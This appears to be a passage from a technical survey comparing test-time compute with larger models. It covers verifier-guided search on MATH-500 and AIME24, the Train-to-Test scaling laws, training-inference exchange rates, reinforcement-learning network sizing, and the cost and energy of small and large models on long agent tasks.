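Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, made a much bolder claim for small models. They ran Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with verifiers of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and chose among best-of-N, beam search and a more varied form of beam search. They tested the models on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, and AIME24, the 30 problems of a harder American competition from 2024. The table shows the percentage of problems that the Llama models solved.

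| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | best test-time method | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| 1 billion | the same, 512 candidates | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 billion | best test-time method | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| 405 billion | one answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |

The 1-billion-parameter model solves only 26.0% of MATH-500 with a single answer, so the gain from extra compute is very large. With that compute, it leads the largest model by 0.8 points, or four problems. On AIME24, it solved three problems and the largest model solved seven. Increasing the number of candidates to 512 lowered its AIME24 score from five problems to three, though a difference of two problems could be chance.

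The result also depends on which compute is counted. At equal lengths, one answer from the 405-billion-parameter model takes as many FLOPs as 405 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model, so generating 512 candidates with the small model takes more FLOPs than the large model's single answer, even before the verifier runs. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier processes each candidate once, the total is about ten times the FLOPs of the large model's answer (512 × (1 + 7) / 405). With a 72-billion-parameter verifier, it is about 92 times.

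Liu and colleagues report FLOPs for the 3-billion-parameter model but not for the smaller one. They list 3.07 × 10¹⁷ inference FLOPs for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion-parameter one, with no separate entry for a verifier. If the 3-billion-parameter model's figure covers only generating solutions, adding a 7-billion-parameter verifier would raise it to about 10¹⁸, or 2.4 times the large model's total. When training compute is included, the 3-billion-parameter model uses less compute overall, because it took about 225 times fewer training FLOPs.

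### What the verifier contributes

A strong verifier adds mathematical ability of its own, and in this experiment it could be many times larger than the model it guided. The figure of 1 billion parameters therefore covers only the model that writes the solutions.

Poor verifiers can make extra compute useless. When Liu and colleagues guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the weaker verifiers, search did worse than majority vote, which uses no verifier. With the stronger ones, search kept improving as the budget grew. One problem asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Beam search with one verifier used 890 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 660. With another verifier, it used 2,419 tokens and gave the correct answer, 2,220. The first verifier was trained on shorter solutions, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this makes it favour short ones.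 So two searches with the same number of candidates can differ more than twofold in FLOPs.

According to Liu and colleagues, the verifiers' training data included MATH but not AIME24. This may be one reason search helped less on AIME24, although the verifiers also made mistakes on MATH, such as giving high scores to steps with clear errors.

A larger model's advantage depends on whether a verifier is present. The next table gives MATH-500 scores (in percent) for several sizes of Qwen2.5.

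| Parameters | One answer | Majority vote | Best test-time method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| 3 billion | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 14 billion | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| 72 billion | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raises the score by 7 points when each model gives a single answer, but by less than 1 point when each uses its best test-time method. With those methods, the gains from size level off at about 7 billion parameters. Small models did better with step-by-step search, while the largest did better with best-of-N, presumably because they make fewer mistakes that a verifier needs to catch early.

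### An 8-billion-parameter model against one with 70 billion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite result at an ACL student workshop. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, and two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. None of their four methods uses a trained verifier:

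- Majority vote works as described above.
- In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it.
- In debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds.
- In mixture-of-agents, several copies write answers, the next layer of copies combines them into new answers, and a final copy writes the result.

With a single chain of thought, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 53% in every configuration, including some that used more compute than the large model's single answer. At equal compute, its best configuration was about 13% less accurate than the large model. The statistical uncertainty is about ±3 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

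Extra compute did help the larger model. With up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer, majority vote reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%, though about five times the compute gave most of the gain. The best result is a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute. A single answer from the larger model scored more than 11 points higher than the most heavily scaled 8-billion-parameter configuration, a gain of at least 3.6 points per doubling of parameters. By the equal-gain rule, a designer with this budget should choose the larger model first and then add samples.

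In another experiment, Wunderlich and colleagues mixed the two sizes in a mixture-of-agents system with 15 intermediate answers and one final one:

| Model for the 15 intermediate answers | Model for the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 71.4% |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 52.9% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 51.2% |

On this test, a strong model scored 64.3% when it answered the questions on its own, and more than 11 points lower when it combined weak answers instead.

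Two features of the set-up may have hurt the small model. Both models ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, which may damage a small model more. Wunderlich and colleagues also measured compute as estimated running time, which includes the time to move weights out of memory, rather than in FLOPs alone.

### Why the results differ

Both studies test the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, so comparing them partly shows the benchmark's effect. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues measured 65.2% for a single answer from the larger model and 49.8% for one from the smaller. Majority voting raised the smaller model's accuracy to 66.4%, and verifier-guided methods raised it to 80.6%. The vote may have used far more than the roughly nine samples that would match the larger model's FLOPs. Even so, voting alone about matched the larger model on MATH-500, while no configuration came close on MMLU-Pro.

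Missing knowledge probably accounts for part of the difference. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already knows the basic facts and the hard part is drawing inferences from them. A model that never learned a fact about law or chemistry can't recover it by answering 20 times. Similarly, repetition helped the looped models much more on reasoning tests than on factual questions.

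The answer format may matter too. On an open-ended problem, wrong answers tend to scatter, so a correct answer that appears 30% of the time can win a vote if no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. On a multiple-choice question, wrong answers fall on a few options, and one tempting option can collect most of the votes, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

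Good verifiers are also easier to find in some subjects than others. Researchers have trained strong step-by-step verifiers for mathematics, and these turned modest gains from voting into large ones. The MMLU-Pro study had no comparable verifier, and its finding that small models lose without one agrees with the majority-vote test by Snell and colleagues. That finding conflicts with the large gains in mathematics only if both are read as general claims about small models.

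A low success rate on a single attempt limits the gains from more samples, even with a strong verifier. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, tested an adaptive system on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In each of ten rounds per problem, the model plans an approach, selects tools such as self-checking, and picks a search method. A 7-billion-parameter verifier scores the steps and chooses the final solution. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 65.4% on MATH-500, but only from 3.3% to 10.0% on AIME24. The gains were weaker on MATH-500's most difficult level, which Bilal and colleagues attribute to less reliable verifier scores.

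The MATH-500 score is almost the same as the 65.2% that Liu and colleagues measured for one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. But generating ten answers with an 8-billion-parameter model and checking each with a 7-billion-parameter verifier takes at least twice the FLOPs of that one answer, not counting the planning and any additional search. The studies' set-ups also differ, as the 8-billion-parameter model's single answer scored 43.8% in one and 49.8% in the other.

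In the MMLU-Pro study by Wunderlich and colleagues, extra compute raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions that it usually failed, and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. Snell and colleagues saw little progress on their hardest questions, but they defined "hard" differently. Wunderlich and colleagues included every question that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, so some had a success rate high enough for more samples to help. The hardest group in Snell and colleagues' study was the fifth of questions on which a weaker model did worst, and that model rarely solved them.

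### Matching memory traffic as well as FLOPs

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2025), which Wunderlich and colleagues cite, concluded that estimates based on FLOPs overstate how well small models do with test-time compute. When memory access is also counted, extra test-time compute is better used on models above a threshold size than on smaller ones.

A small model that samples hundreds of long answers can be slower than its FLOPs suggest, because the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which shrinks more slowly than the parameter count. Halving a network's width cuts its parameters to about a quarter but only halves each token's entry in the cache. At equal FLOPs, the narrower model can write about four answers for each one from the wider model, and the caches for those four answers together take up about twice as much memory as the wider model's single cache.

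### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

On hard mathematics, training a model to reason at length helped more than sampling many short solutions. Liu and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models. One was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model that used search and a 72-billion-parameter verifier. The other was trained on 800,000 reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and gave a single long answer.

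| Model with 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one answer | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary, search with a large verifier | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Trained on long reasoning, one answer | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Trained on long reasoning, with search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

The scores are nearly equal on the easier test but far apart on the harder one. Some of the gap must come from what the model learned from its much larger teacher rather than from the length of its answers. The two uses of compute can also add to each other, since search raised the reasoning model's AIME24 score by 20 points (last row).

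In the MMLU-Pro study, self-refinement, in which the model judges its own work, consistently scored below a single chain of thought even though it used more compute. Adding rounds to a debate also lowered accuracy with two copies of the model and made no noticeable difference with more copies. On a second benchmark and with the smaller model, additional rounds sometimes helped, but the best debate result always used only two rounds. Each round also lengthens the text that every copy has to read, so later rounds take more compute.

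Snell and colleagues' revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The likely reason is that its training sequences contained only wrong answers before the final correct one, so it never learned to leave a correct answer alone. To compensate, they picked an answer from the whole chain of revisions, by vote or with a verifier, instead of taking the last one. With that change, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers.

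Models trained for long reasoning may have a related problem, "overthinking", where additional reasoning hurts performance. Wunderlich and colleagues cite *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) among other works on this problem. They tested no reasoning models themselves, so the harm they measured comes from rewriting and debate.

The FLOPs used for longer reasoning could also be used to run a larger model. When Boizard and colleagues compared the two at equal FLOPs, longer reasoning lost most of its advantage, except on open-ended tasks. The AIME24 scores are consistent with that exception.

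### How much room the benchmarks leave

MATH-500 can no longer separate strong models. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of it, leaving about 14 problems unsolved. Even the ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts on each of three quarters of the problems. With scores this close to the ceiling, a larger model has little room to do better, and a small model with a verifier will appear to have caught up.

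AIME24 scores had more room for improvement then, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with search scored 83.3%, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a difference of about one problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on MATH-500. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so both benchmarks are now mainly useful for comparing small or older models.

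Comparing more samples with a larger model is most informative on questions that the small model sometimes solves and the large model sometimes misses, so a harder benchmark isn't always better. On AMO-Bench, a more difficult mathematics test, the adaptive system of Bilal and colleagues doubled the score of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only from 2% to 4%. Those scores are too low to tell whether more samples or a larger model would be the better use of compute.

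## Counting training: how large a model to train when the test-time budget is known

A comparison at equal inference FLOPs leaves out the compute used to train the two networks. Snell and colleagues' formula converts the larger model's extra training compute into samples for the smaller one, but it still compares two models that already exist. A developer who hasn't trained a model yet can choose both its size and the amount of training text to suit the number of answers it will write, such as 30 per question.

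### The usual recipe assumes one answer

Most developers start from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with their language model Chinchilla, the same law that Schwethelm and colleagues adapted for looped models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, so at a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. By the equal-gain rule, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. In Chinchilla's fit, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of the budget, and practitioners use a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. With 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, that means 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

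Many released models are smaller than the rule implies. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, about 890 per parameter. Such overtraining uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each answer. At a fixed training budget, a model away from the balance point has a higher loss, so *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) advises matching two models on quality before concluding that the smaller one saves compute in use.

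### The Train-to-Test law

In April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues extended the recipe to repeated sampling in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Their Train-to-Test law chooses N, D and the number of samples k together, under two limits:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

C_inf is the inference compute per output token, summed over all k samples. Training and inference compute have separate limits, so a developer can't use FLOPs saved in training to draw more samples. The combined total would be 6ND + 2NkT, where T is the number of answer tokens the model delivers while it is in use. To compute it, a developer would have to forecast T.

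Success means that at least one of the k samples is right, a measure called pass@k. The first version of the law models the average of −log(pass@k) by adding one term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

At a fixed inference budget, k is C_inf/(2N), so the new term becomes G · (2N/C_inf)^γ and grows with the size of the model. The best split then satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

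The equal-gain rule still applies, with training text as a third resource. A larger model now means less training text as well as fewer samples, so the best choice shifts to a smaller model trained on more text.

The second version predicts pass@k itself. The obvious shortcut is to convert the loss into an average accuracy p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this overestimates the result. Suppose a model gets one question right 20% of the time and another never. Its average accuracy is 10%, and the shortcut gives 65% for ten samples. The true figure is 89% on the first question and zero on the second, or 45% on average. Roberts and colleagues therefore assume that success rates vary across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The pretraining loss sets both the mean of the distribution and its spread, and pass@k follows as

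1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b),

where a and b are the parameters of the distribution and B is the Beta function.

### What the tests covered

The fits use 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on web text with up to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study, and Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21, which were overtrained. When they fitted the law to the 85 alone and predicted the other 21, the relative error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second. Both versions gave predictions that were somewhat too optimistic.

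The direct comparison fixes training compute at 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and inference compute at 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, about one pass of a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows five of the eight tasks. The budget determines the sample counts, which need not be whole numbers because the formula accepts fractions.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Samples | pass@k | Best model by the usual recipe | Samples | pass@k |
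|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 37 million | 27 | 1.4% | 901 million | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 149 million | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

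The overtrained model won on all eight tasks, but it was also trained on far more text. By the 6ND rule, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the 901-million-parameter model on about 5, well below the usual 20. So on five of the eight tasks, the larger model was undertrained.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained model reached 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the model trained by the usual recipe, when both were fine-tuned only on the answers. Fine-tuning moved the best model size slightly closer to the usual recipe's, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

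These tests favour sampling in an important way, because pass@k assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. A weaker verifier would make each extra sample less useful and should raise the best model size. The answers are also short, and the scores come from the probability that each model gives to the correct one. The forecast of extreme overtraining for large models is a long extrapolation to 10²⁵ training FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the data.

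### Exchange rates between training and inference

Before the Train-to-Test law, developers had only rules of thumb. Villalobos and Atkinson compiled the best-known set for Epoch AI in 2023. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Jones's 10-for-15 rate in Hex falls within this range. For tasks with sequential reasoning, they expected that 100 to 1,000 times more inference could make up for a hundredfold cut. For tasks where a program can easily check each attempt, such as coding against automatic tests, they expected that 100,000 to a million times more could make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut. They had little confidence in this last range, which extends the fitted curve over twice the span of the data, and in a similar test on mathematics the gains leveled off.

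A rate of this kind also determines how to divide a total budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an example in which a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model. If ten times more training allows ten times less inference, the laboratory can move to 10 and 10, and its total falls from 101 to 20. In general, suppose that cutting training by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) takes α orders more inference. The total is lowest when

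α · (inference compute) = β · (training compute),

so training gets a share α/(α + β) of the whole. The rate has to be very lopsided before one side should dominate. Even if tenfold less training needs a hundredfold more inference, training gets two thirds.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the rate from public test results by grouping models by training compute and averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300 output tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders. By the budget rule above, a gap of 1.16 orders would put 54% of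 total compute into training.

The smaller model uses fewer FLOPs per token, though, so the ratio of tokens could greatly overstate the ratio of inference compute. If the models had followed the Chinchilla recipe, ten times the training compute would mean about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model would then need 14 times the tokens but only about 4.5 times the FLOPs. An exact correction isn't possible with these data, because the training compute of most closed models is an estimate and each group contains few models.

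OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger took nine times the training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 against 3.6 billion), because both are mixture-of-experts models. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The comparison uses only a few reasoning-effort settings per model, but the results are consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's conclusion that no single exchange rate between training and test-time compute holds across tasks.

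The return on extra training compute also depends on the kind of training. Reasoning models go through a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read the returns off charts that OpenAI published. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so a tenfold increase in RL improves scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference. That could still be worthwhile when RL was a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining and cuts the tokens needed for every later answer threefold. Once RL uses as much compute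 as pretraining, the same step multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the data too thin for a firm rate. The original charts have few points, and in another study, at much smaller scale, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. It also estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so a model that is too expensive to sample heavily at release may become affordable to sample heavily later.

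### When an extra sample beats extra training

Measured exchange rates give little indication of why they vary from task to task. Two recent theoretical papers use models simple enough to solve exactly. Both compare samples with training data and hold model size fixed.

In Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, the model learns a linear rule from noisy examples. For a new input it draws k candidate answers from a bell curve with standard deviation s, whose centre misses the true answer by Δ. A scorer then ranks the candidates by their distance from its own estimate of the answer. If the scorer is perfect and k is large, the expected squared error of the chosen candidate is

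(π s²/k²) · exp(Δ²/s²).

The error falls as 1/k² because doubling the number of draws roughly halves the distance between the closest one and the truth, which quarters the squared error. Training affects the exponential factor, because more training data shrink Δ. If the centre is 2 standard deviations off, the model needs about 7 times as many samples as a centred model to reach the same error, and at 3 standard deviations it needs about 90 times as many. Once Δ is small compared with s, further data barely help, while each doubling of samples still cuts the error to a quarter. Harder tasks, which here means noisier ones, make Δ larger relative to s and so weaken the case for sampling.

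With a poor scorer, the error first falls and then rises as k grows, as it did when V-GPS chose among robot actions. Halder and Pehlevan found the same pattern when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered school mathematics problems and a general-purpose language model judged the answers. When they instead used a verifier trained to check each reasoning step, the error fell almost steadily.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, models how training changes the value of a sample, assuming a perfect verifier. In the model, some questions are inherently harder than others, and the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b). The exponent b is small for a poorly trained model, rises as training reduces its error, and stops at a limit set by the hardest questions. Halving the failures takes about ten times as many samples if b is 0.3 and twice as many if b is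 1. Levi concludes that compute should go into training until b levels off and into samples after that. In a small test with a language model trained on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, b did rise and then level off.

The second version of the Train-to-Test law can show this effect because its distribution of success rates changes with the loss, whereas the first version uses one exponent γ for every model. Both papers still suggest using more training text before drawing more samples, though Levi's model can't be used to determine how large the network should be.

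### Fine-tuning for a known number of samples

Even after the size is settled, a developer can train for the sampling budget. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, change how much each example counts. If the model gets a question right with probability p and will have n attempts at it, they multiply the usual training signal by

n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^n).

With 64 attempts, a question the model solves 1% of the time keeps about 72% of its weight. A question it solves 10% of the time keeps less than 1%, because the model will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts. The method adds no training compute.

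On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model with standard fine-tuning solved 15.8% of problems in one attempt and 59.8% within 64. The version tuned for 64 attempts solved 13.5% in one attempt and 67.6% within 64. So models of the same size and training compute can rank differently at one attempt and at 64. For majority voting, the gains from this kind of tuning were only about 1 to 3 points, with standard errors near 2.

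### The best network size for a reinforcement-learning agent

There is a similar sizing problem for agents that learn by trial and error, which train on experience instead of text. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (October 2026) measured the best network size in two games with randomly generated levels, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Total training compute is C = M · D, where M is the FLOPs used per observation and D is the number of observations. At each budget they trained networks of several widths, ten times each, and rated the agents in Elo by comparing their scores on the same levels.

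The best network size M grew with the budget C as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the budget, the best network is about 2.7 times larger and trains on about 3.7 times as much experience. The exponent is close to the 0.5 for language models and below the 0.6 that Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four and Pentago. When fitted on budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the law overestimated the best size at 10¹⁸ by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax, but using those sizes lowered Elo by only 8 and 25 points. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the agents ended about 80 points below their predicted Elo. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion observations and the earlier agent used 4 billion.

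The trend also broke down once, in Craftax, where a larger network was better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think that at 3 × 10¹⁴ the agents were swapping one skill for another, which takes more experience but no extra capacity. The agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter the dungeon.

These agents make one pass through the network per decision, so a network 2.7 times larger uses 2.7 times the compute per move. Zheng and colleagues note that planning steps would also count towards the budget, but leave agents that plan to future work. The Train-to-Test result suggests that such agents should have smaller networks and more experience. In Connect Four, however, a larger budget per move favoured larger networks.

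## Language-model agents on long tasks: more attempts, longer sessions or a larger model

Language-model agents do long tasks, such as repairing a program or updating a customer's order. The model calls a tool, reads the result and runs again. Each run is a step, and later steps depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can ruin the task. A designer with extra compute can run more attempts from the beginning, let one session continue for longer, or use a larger model at every step.

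### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability ρ, independently of the others, and any wrong step spoils the task. An attempt at L steps then succeeds with probability ρ^L. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, combine this with the cost of a step, r. An attempt costs r · L, and the agent needs 1/ρ^L attempts on average for each success, so the expected cost per completed task is

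r · L / ρ^L.

For example, suppose a small model succeeds at 98% of steps, while a large model succeeds at 99.9% but uses ten times as much compute per step.

| Steps | Small model succeeds in one attempt | Large model succeeds in one attempt | Small model, cost per success | Large model, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 98% | 30 | 204 |
| 50 | 36% | 95% | 137 | 526 |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 754 | 1,105 |
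| 120 | 9% | 89% | 1,355 | 1,353 |
| 200 | 2% | 82% | 11,371 | 2,443 |

The small model is cheaper up to about 120 steps. In general, a cheap model a and a more reliable model b break even at

L* = ln(r_b/r_a) / ln(ρ_b/ρ_a),

which here is ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.98). The difference in price counts once, while the difference in reliability counts again at every step. The result is very sensitive to the small model's reliability. At 97% per step the break-even point falls to 78 steps, and at 99% it rises to 254.

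Unlimited restarts favour the small model. Suppose instead that the budget covers one attempt by the large model or ten by the small one. At 50 steps, the small model succeeds at least once 99% of the time, against 95% for the large model. At 100 steps, the figures are 76% and 90%. The two have equal chances of success at about 72 steps. At 100 steps, the small model still uses less compute per success, because it stops once an attempt works and uses 57% of its budget on average, but it more often finishes without a success.

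### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is constant throughout the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this assumption on nine language models and four kinds of artificial task. The ρ^L form fit success better than two alternatives did in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In most of the others, a strong model stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and an agent that had made one error rarely recovered.

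Short tests can therefore make an agent look too reliable. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate dropped to 67% with eight and 27% with sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, a 27% success rate at sixteen links would imply 72% at four. The reported rates are in steps of about 7 points, so each is based on only a few trials.

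Agents may fail more often on long tasks because the model has more text to read. In *Staying on Task* (2026), which tests long and exhaustive jobs such as sorting, overall accuracy fell from 0.909 at 4,000 tokens to 0.554 at 128,000. But when Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see, while keeping the number of steps equal, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), seven of nine models became less reliable on longer tasks, but the score for extracting data from documents was 0.81 on both short and long tasks.

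A changing error rate doesn't necessarily remove the break-even point. Siraj and Barbati replace ρ^L with the measured success rate at each length. If the cost per step stays constant and the small model's success rate keeps falling relative to the large one's, the better choice between the two models changes at most once as length increases.

The break-even point also depends on the cost of a failed attempt. The formula assumes that errors are noticed only after the agent finishes an attempt. If the agent stops at the first wrong step, the break-even point in the example moves from 120 steps to about 185. If a program can check every step and undo a wrong one, errors no longer compound. A correct step then costs on average 1/0.98, or 1.02, with the small model and 10.01 with the large one, so the small model is cheaper at any length.

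Checks at longer intervals help almost as much. If a check every 20 steps uses no compute, and the agent restarts from the last correct point when a check fails, a 200-step task takes about 300 units of compute with the small model and 2,040 with the large one. Without checks, the task takes 11,371 units with the small model and 2,443 with the large one.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built a system of this kind. A manager defines one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. The executor then starts afresh, and only the record of verified facts carries over. With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mittal's agents did worse with a shortened history, whereas this one did better.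 The audited record may explain the difference, because it preserves what the agent has established. The comparison holds the model fixed but not the compute, since the manager and the auditor also run the model in every round.

Restarts may also be less useful than the formula implies. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands one of its tools may fail at the same step every time, so more attempts won't help. Other tasks allow no second attempt because a step, such as a payment, can't be undone. If the agent needs a 90% chance of succeeding on the first try, the small model in the example can handle tasks of up to 5 steps and the large one up to 105.

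### Energy per completed task

Siraj and Barbati tested their formula on 15 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In the "order" task, the agent kept a running total as lines were added to or removed from a customer's order. In the "tools" task, it had to make the right tool call for each request about a customer's five orders. Every model made 15 runs of 150 steps on each task, on one graphics card. A task of length L counted as complete if the first L steps were all correct. Retries carried no penalty, and they measured the card's energy use per completed task. The table gives the task lengths at which a model of each size used the least energy per completed task.

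| Model size (parameters) | Order task | Tools task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 to 2 steps | 1 to 4 steps |
| 1.7 billion | never | 5 to about 20 |
| 3 billion | 3 to about 100 | about 20 to 30 |
| 8 billion | above about 100 | about 30 to 50 or 60 |
| 27 billion | never | above 50 or 60 |

At 20 steps in the order task, a 3-billion-parameter model used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 kilojoules used by a 27-billion model. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion model used 39 kilojoules, almost four times the 10.4 kilojoules used by an 8-billion model. In the tools task, larger models began to use less energy per completed task than smaller ones at far fewer steps, because the task was harder. The most reliable model made an error about once in 80 steps in the tools task, compared with once in 2,000 in the order task.

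The formula matched the observed break-even points fairly well. The predicted length fell within the 95% confidence interval for 72 of the 88 points that Siraj and Barbati observed, and the median error was 9 steps in the order task and 4 in the tools task. But the reliability estimates came from the same runs as the observed break-even points, so the agreement doesn't show that the formula can forecast new cases.

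These comparisons match energy, not FLOPs. On the order task, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters used 29 and 30 joules per step, although the larger one needs almost three times the FLOPs per token. Energy per step also rose as the conversation grew, up to fourfold over 150 steps for the smallest models but by a quarter or less for the largest, which makes the break-even point come earlier. The figures cover only the graphics card, not the rest of the computer, cooling or model training.

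Larger models were not always more reliable. In the tools task, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 made slightly fewer errors per step than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and used about a third less energy. Mittal likewise found only a weak correlation (0.36) between reliability per step and the logarithm of model size. A larger model is worth its extra compute on long tasks only if its steps are more reliable.

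### A longer session or a second attempt

Many long tasks have no single right answer. An agent that writes faster code or a better prediction program can keep improving its result, and an automatic scorer can pick the best version. On these tasks, a longer session might help more than a restart, because the agent keeps what it has learned.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a machine-learning task, predicting the categories of nodes in a network. The agents used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and could submit their program to a hidden scorer as they worked. Scores run from 0 to 100.

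| Use of compute | Agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 6 hours | 6 | 52.0 |
| One agent, 12 hours | 12 | 52.7 |
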